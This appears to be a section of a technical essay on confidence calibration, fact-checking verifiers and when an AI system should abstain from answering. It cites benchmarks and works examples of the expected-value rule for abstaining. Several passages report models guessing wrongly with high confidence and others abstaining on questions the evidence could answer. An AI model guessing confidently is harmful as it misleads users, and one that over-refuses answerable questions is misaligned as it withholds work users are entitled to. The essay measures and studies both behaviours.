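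Token probabilities can even rank wrong answers above right ones. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare diseases, the calibration error of a model with 32 billion parameters rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest. The ROC-AUC of its token probabilities fell from 0.79 to 0.36, which means it usually gave its wrong answers higher probabilities than its right ones. Yet its stated confidence ranked its answers on the rarest diseases well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.905. For the two smallest models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, stated confidence was close to useless on the rarest diseases. A developer would have to test each model and method on rare subjects, because good results on common ones don't carry over.

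#### Low-resource languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of small models on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. It measured a model's confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. The table shows results for two models on four-option questions, with all measures in percentages.

| Model and language | Accuracy | Calibration error | ROC-AUC |
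| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, English | 61.2 | 4.6 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3, Swahili | 32.2 | 23.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3, Yoruba | 27.4 | 8.2 | 58.0 |
| Aya, English | 57.4 | 20.7 | 74.7 |
| Aya, Swahili | 31.3 | 32.0 | 58.2 |
| Aya, Yoruba | 26.4 | 30.1 | 60.7 |

Llama 3 was barely more accurate than a random guess in Yoruba, and its confidence was about as low. This makes it look well calibrated, but it is not much use for checking claims. Aya, which Cohere built for many languages, was just as inaccurate in Yoruba but far more confident.

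All eight families were worse at separating right from wrong answers outside English, and they did better in languages with more text on the web. More multilingual training seems to narrow the gap in calibration. Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, had a calibration error of 12.1 in English and an average of 13.7 in other languages. Training a model to follow instructions can worsen calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning in high-resource languages made models more confident in low-resource ones, with little or no gain in accuracy.

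### Searching only when in doubt

A system can use these estimates to decide when to search. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines two signals. The first, certainty, is the difference between the total probabilities of the tokens for "true" and "false" in the model's reply. If the two most probable tokens stand for the same verdict, the system sets certainty to 1.

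That exception can hide uncertainty. Suppose the model gives "True" 30%, "true" 25%, "False" 24% and "false" 21%. The method assigns the maximum certainty because the top two tokens both mean true, even though the totals are 55% to 45%, a difference of only 0.10.

The second signal is consistency. The model writes several explanations assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false. Another model estimates how strongly the explanations in each pair contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average estimate. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct answer will name Canberra under either assumption, so its consistency will be high.

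The two signals determine what happens next.

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Gives a verdict without searching |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations disagree most |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing and searches for that |
| Low | Low | Runs a longer search in several rounds |

With GPT-4o, this system beat four others on all three datasets tested. The clearest gain was on false claims in HoVER, a set of claims that each require several facts, where it scored 0.76 out of 1 and the best alternative scored 0.68. The combined signal was better calibrated than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but it was still off by 13 to 33 percentage points, and consistency alone had a lower calibration error in nine of the 15.

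The method has no suitable verdict when the search returns nothing. Wang and colleagues left out SciFact claims labelled "not enough info" and scored only true and false verdicts. The prompt for the longest search also requires one of those two. With no evidence, the model would have to rely on its own knowledge for the same claims on which the system had found that knowledge unreliable. Adding "insufficient" as a third verdict would be an easy fix for the three routes that search.

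It wouldn't help with the first route, where the system never finds that the sources don't address the claim. Consistency may not prevent this for obscure subjects. If asked about the charity's 400 patients, a model might write general remarks about clinics under both assumptions. These remarks wouldn't contradict each other, so consistency would be high, and only low certainty would trigger a search.

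### When the verifier shares the writer's mistakes

The second objection is about mistakes that two models have in common. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the chances that each model accepts one, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both accept = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)).

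Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both models would accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for the models' text outputs, that share rises to 8%. The second model then accepts 40% of the false claims that fooled the first, twice its usual rate.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, depending on the dataset and the method. So agreement between two models is much weaker evidence that a claim is true than it seems.

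*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. So although better models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch.

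#### Does a different model help?

Using the same model as writer and verifier is probably the worst choice. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept their own errors, even after the researchers adjusted for some verifiers being more lenient in general. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar bias when models checked solutions to problems. The bias extended to models of the same family, and verifiers less similar to the writer were more reliable.

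For factual claims, using a checker from a different model family seems to help less. When Gorbett and colleagues used one kind of probe to read verdicts from models' internal states, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Models from different companies may reason differently about a problem but still have been trained on the same wrong statement from the web. The test used fixed claims that neither model had written, so errors may overlap more when one model checks another's text.

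In LLMpedia, both the writer and the verifier were OpenAI models, but the verifier had to base its verdicts on documents. If Saeed and Razniewski had let it judge the remaining 30.5% of claims from memory, it would probably have marked some invented claims as true because they seemed plausible to both models.

Agreement can mislead even when the models make no mistake of their own. A model trained in 2027 may have the charity's website in its training data. If the model learned the figure of 400 patients from that website, its agreement with the figure doesn't corroborate the website.

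## When a system should abstain

When the sources don't settle a claim, a system can abstain or judge it using the model's own knowledge. The better choice depends on how likely that judgment is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### The rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify something. The same reasoning works for fact-checking. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and abstaining is worth 0. If a verdict has a chance *p* of being right, giving it is worth on average

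*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

This is at least 0, the value of abstaining, when

*p* ≥ *L* / (1 + *L*).

If a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. If a wrong verdict does half as much harm as a right one does good, 33% is enough.

Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims. The sources contain enough evidence to settle 40 of them, and the verifier judges those with 95% accuracy, so it gets 38 right and 2 wrong. The sources contain no evidence on the other 60. The table shows the total points for all 100 claims.

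| What the system does with the 60 open claims | *L* = 4 | *L* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstains | 30 | 37 |
| Falls back and is right 60% of the time | −30 | 61 |
| Falls back and is right 90% of the time | 60 | 88 |

At 60% accuracy, falling back adds 36 correct verdicts and 24 wrong ones. The wrong ones subtract 96 points when *L* is 4 but only 12 when it is 0.5, so the same verifier should abstain in the first case and answer in the second.

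With *L* at 0.5, even tossing a coin would earn 15 points on the open claims. Every claim here is either true or false, so the more likely verdict always has at least a 50% chance of being right, and abstaining can only improve the expected score if *L* is above 1. Ordinary accuracy gives no credit for either an abstention or an error, which amounts to setting *L* at 0, so optimising for it will produce a system that never abstains.

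The rule applies to each claim separately. The 60% might be an average of 15 claims on which the verifier is right 90% of the time and 45 on which it is guessing. With *L* at 4, answering only the 15 would bring the total to 37.5 points, better than any blanket policy for that verifier. This works only if the verifier's confidence separates the two groups. If it is 90% confident about all 60, it will answer them all and the total will be −30. When confidence estimates are off by different amounts for different kinds of claim, a separate threshold for each kind can do better than a single one.

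#### Unequal costs

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) treats wrongly supporting a scientific claim as worse than wrongly refuting one, because endorsing an ineffective treatment usually does more harm than withholding judgment. If a system loses 9 points for false support and 4 for false refutation, "supported" needs a 90% chance of being right and "refuted" needs 80%.

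One system splits a claim into conditions and compares each with the evidence. It marks the claim as refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and as supported only if the evidence supports all of them. Across six models, abstaining when confidence was low reduced errors considerably, while the choice of model affected accuracy only modestly.

The confidence measure has a weakness because it comes from whichever critical condition has the clearest evidence. Suppose a claim says that Joan Pettifer founded the charity and that it holds a national grant. If strong evidence supports the first part and weak evidence seems to contradict the second, the system will refute the whole claim with its high confidence in the first part.

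If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining scores 0, the threshold for answering is a confidence of *L*/(1 + *L*). *Learning with Rejection*, a paper on classifiers that may decline to answer, points out that abstaining can mean another medical test or passing a caller to a member of staff. If abstaining loses *c* points, the threshold falls to (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* at 4 and *c* at 1, it is 60% instead of 80%.

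### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know something. Its benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. The models get no documents or search tools, and they are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

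Leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates for two newer OpenAI models, 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model with a guessing rate of 50% can have fewer than half of its answers wrong. Only about a fifth of Claude Opus 5.5's answers are wrong, because it answers so many questions correctly. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule with *L* = 1. The next table adds the score for *L* = 4. The percentages for Opus follow from its published score and guessing rate.

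| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | −4 |

Opus has the most correct answers, Carbon has the best published score, and the two Gemini models tie when errors are penalised more heavily. With *L* at 4, Opus would score slightly lower than a model that abstained on every question. Opus might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty, so the last column shows only how it behaves under the benchmark's instructions.

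Guessing rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The firm revised the questions in October, so those figures aren't strictly comparable with the ones above.

### Combining confidence with evidence

A system that retrieves documents can also use their sufficiency to decide when to abstain. Joren and colleagues' method, selective generation, combines the model's estimated probability that its answer is right with a second model's classification of the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient. A simple statistical model uses both to predict errors, and the system abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, which the developer can adjust according to how serious errors would be. Joren and colleagues rejected abstaining whenever the text is insufficient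 because models answer many such questions correctly anyway.

Adding the sufficiency signal to confidence raised the proportion of correct answers by 2% to 10% for 2024 Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, compared with using confidence alone at the same answer rate (the share of questions the system answers). The gain varied a lot between datasets. For Gemma 27B, it exceeded 10% on one set of questions but was zero on a harder set, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time and its confidence already predicted most of the errors.

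Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 questions, and in one version they replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know".

| Llama 3.1 8B with documents, harder set | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 19.6% | 53.6% | 26.8% |
| Trained on correct answers only | 29.2% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Trained with "I don't know" where the text was insufficient | 25.0% | 38.8% | 36.2% |

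Both trained versions answer more questions correctly than the original model, but they also make more mistakes. Once *L* exceeds about 0.8, the original model has the best score of the three. When *L* is 1, all three scores are negative, so a system that declined every question would score higher.

### Text that almost answers the question

Models abstain most reliably when the retrieved text makes it clear that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) sorts unanswerable questions by what six models' searches returned. The models abstained on 89% to 99% of the questions when all the evidence indicated that there was no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when all of it seemed to offer one. The searches returned different evidence for different questions, so some of that gap may come from the questions themselves.

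*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) isolates one reason to abstain, which is that the source text is accurate but too general. For example, a page may say that the drug lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia, when the question asks which specific disease it treats and the answer is familial hyperlipidemia. Models could choose one of five diseases or "not enough information". The table shows how Qwen2.5 7B responded.

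| What the page contains | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The specific disease | 71.7% | 3.8% | 24.5% |
| Only its broader category | 26.5% | 18.1% | 55.3% |
| Neither | 13.8% | 2.5% | 83.8% |

Whether the broader category helps depends on *L*. Having it instead of nothing raises the score per 100 questions from about 13 to 17 when *L* is 0.5, but lowers the score from 4 to −46 when *L* is 4.

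The three rows cover different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited pages that named the right disease. When they replaced the name with its category, the models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often than when they deleted the sentences containing the name. Neither a larger model nor an explicit instruction to abstain in such cases solved the problem.

The answer format probably matters, because no model named the exact disease from such a page when it had to write its own answer. A list of options shows the model a specific answer, and so does a grounding check, which starts from an existing claim. All the models in this experiment are small and date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

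#### One added sentence

An instruction worked much better in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot using three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. With no instruction about gaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say which parts it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover, while Haiku withheld none.

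The remaining errors were subtler, such as a flat "No" based on material in which many job sites prohibit bots. Mohammadi counts this as an added claim because it turns "many" into "all". When Haiku judged its own answers to covered parts, the measured rate of such additions was 2%. With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate for the same answers was 17%. Mohammadi also cites earlier work on small models in which an instruction to abstain worked when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. That fits the difference between the two experiments, so a developer should test an instruction on text that nearly answers the question as well as on irrelevant text.

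### Abstaining too often

A model can pass any test of unanswerable questions by never answering. *Know2Guess* (2026) therefore measures how often a model abstains when it should and when it should not. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. For Mistral Small 3.2, the rates were 93.9% and 3.6%, which is a much better balance unless errors are extremely harmful.

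Among older models, bigger ones don't seem to be better at abstaining. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets, size had almost no effect on how often models abstained when they should. Their success ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models with retrieved documents often refuse too much, and that training can reduce this without making their confidence more accurate.

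Accuracy alone can hide the value of abstaining. With the small corpora, the system that Pavlíček and colleagues traced was right on 65 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims, and always answering "refuted" would have been right on 66. But the system answered "insufficient" on 30 claims and failed to finish one. On the other 69, it was right 59 times and wrong 10 times. With *L* at 4, those 69 verdicts earn 19 points, while always answering "refuted" earns −70.

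Abstaining doesn't always prevent errors. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) tested a fact-checker built on GPT-5.4 that could answer "uncertain". On 95 claims, it was right 87 times, wrong twice and uncertain six times, for an accuracy of 97.8% on the claims it answered. A version of GPT-5.4 that searched the web and always gave a verdict was also wrong only twice, but it was right 93 times, so it scores six points more whatever the value of *L*. The benchmark included many well-documented subjects, so it doesn't show how the two would compare on claims about the charity.

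### Who gets no answer

A system that uses a single threshold for abstaining may withhold answers mainly from people who use low-resource languages or ask about small places and organisations. These people may need the system most because they already have fewer sources to consult.

Lowering the threshold for them wouldn't solve this. Suppose *L* is 4, so the threshold is 80%, and 85 of 100 English answers reach it but only 30 of 100 Wolof answers do. If the other 70 Wolof answers would be right 60% of the time, giving them would produce 42 correct and 28 wrong answers, a net loss of 70 points. The wrong answers would go to Wolof speakers, who may have no easy way to discover the mistakes.

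That reply assumes the system's confidence matches its accuracy in each language. If its confidence in Wolof is 10 points too low, an 80% threshold is effectively a 90% threshold for Wolof speakers, who lose answers that would have met the standard. Overconfidence, like the Aya model's in Yoruba, could let through too many wrong answers.

Abstention can also be less accurate in some languages. In the NoMIRACL tests, when the text contained the answer, Mistral-7B abstained far more often in Yoruba than in English. But English can also have the higher error rate. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained despite sufficient evidence on 37.0% of its English tasks and 14.8% of its Japanese ones. Japanese isn't a low-resource language, so this result is only a reason to measure each language separately.

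The stakes may differ too. Abstaining does more harm when the user has nowhere else to look, which lowers the confidence threshold for answering, but a wrong answer is also harder to catch, which raises it. If the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, rises from 4 to 9 points and the penalty for abstaining rises from 0 to 1, the threshold stays at 80%.

The objection is a good reason to calibrate confidence separately for each language and to add better sources, but not to accept less accurate answers. Developers should publish both the answer rate and the accuracy for each language, since high accuracy in Wolof means little if the system answers only three questions.

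### Between silence and a verdict

A system that can't settle a claim can still provide useful information. The table lists some options for the claim about the charity's national grant.

| Response | Example | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give an answer marked as unsourced | "It probably holds a grant, but no source confirms this." | Readers may ignore the warning |
| State what was searched | "The register, the website and the local newspaper do not mention a grant." | The claim stays open |
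| Ask the user | "Do you mean the Harbour Health that opened in 2026?" | It helps only if the user has the missing detail |
| Refer the user to a person | "The ministry's grants office can confirm this." | It takes someone's time |
| Check again later | "The charity's first annual accounts may list its grants." | The answer may come too late |

For the grant, the model would do well to state what it searched and refer the user to the ministry. It has no basis for the "probably" in the first example, because the charity opened after the model's training ended. An unsourced answer makes more sense for a detail about Vannevar Bush that the search missed.

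Asking the user is best when the question is unclear. It would keep the verifier from judging the new charity by pages about its older namesake, but it doesn't help when no source exists. If a source answers only part of a question, or answers it only in general terms, the system can report that much and say what is missing. An answer such as "The page says it treats hyperlipidemia but doesn't specify which type" is more useful than a refusal and less risky than guessing the type.

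These responses change the rule, because the alternative to a verdict is no longer worth 0. If a response is worth *v* points, the threshold becomes

(*L* + *v*) / (1 + *L*).

With *L* at 4 and *v* at 0.5, the system should give a verdict only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. A referral that does more harm than good has a negative *v*, which lowers the threshold. Yang notes that abstaining can shift work to human reviewers. If Pavlíček and colleagues' system sent its 30 "insufficient" AVeriTeC claims to a person, the reviewer would spend much of their time on claims that the system might have settled itself, because the annotators had given 24 of the 30 a different label.

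#### Whether readers heed a warning

An answer marked as unsourced is useful only if enough readers heed the warning. Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right and the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*, is 4 points. A reader who takes the answer at face value then loses 1 point on average. Suppose also that a reader who heeds the warning uses the answer as a lead to investigate, which is worth 0.2 points. Giving the marked answer is then better than abstaining only if more than five in six readers heed the warning.

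The abstention studies above don't supply that figure, because they score what models write, not what readers do with it. Mohammadi's scoring counts "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as a claim, because a hedge doesn't cancel what follows it. NPR similarly failed a Meta AI answer because its caveat came too late. Both choices are sensible, but they rest on assumptions about what readers do with such answers.

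To test the effect of a warning directly, researchers could show some people an unsourced answer with no warning, others the same answer with a warning, and others only a statement of what was searched. A day later, they would ask everyone whether the claim is true. They should also ask about unmarked claims on the same page, because readers may assume that anything without a warning has been checked. Until there is good evidence on how warnings affect what readers believe, stating what was searched is safer than offering a guess with a warning, at least when an error would do serious harm.

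### Scoring models instead of serving users

The rule fits a checker that advises users about individual claims, but when a checker scores models, each abstention changes which claims count towards the average.

In an invented example, two models each write 100 claims on the same subjects. Precision is the share of settled claims that the verifier supports.

| Verifier's threshold | Model A: settled, supported | Precision | Model B: settled, supported | Precision |
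| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 90, 81 | 90% | 80, 68 | 85% |
| High | 60, 54 | 90% | 40, 38 | 95% |

Raising the threshold puts model B ahead, although neither model's text has changed. The verifier gave low confidence scores to more of B's claims, including most of the false ones, so the higher threshold excluded them from the precision calculation. Researchers should therefore set the threshold before comparing models and report the answer rate next to the precision.

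Falling back would keep more claims in the score but could favour models that share the verifier's mistakes. It is better to check a random sample of the open claims by hand. Suppose the sources support 36 of 100 claims, refute 4 and leave 60 open. If people investigate a random 20 of the 60 and find 14 true, an estimated 78% of all 100 claims are true, with a range of roughly 65% to 87% because the sample is small. The checker can abstain on every open claim and still produce a fair average, as long as people can determine whether the sampled claims are true. That average is little help to a user who asks about one of the 40 open claims that nobody investigated.

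Scores also need to treat abstentions by the tested model sensibly. RAGAS, a common measure of whether answers stay within their documents, gave less than full marks to all 20 responses Mohammadi tested, including five with no unsupported claims. It counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Artificial Analysis' benchmark avoids that penalty but can be too generous to models that abstain. When Jackson and colleagues introduced it in 2025, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. Reporting the share of questions answered correctly would make such a model easy to spot.
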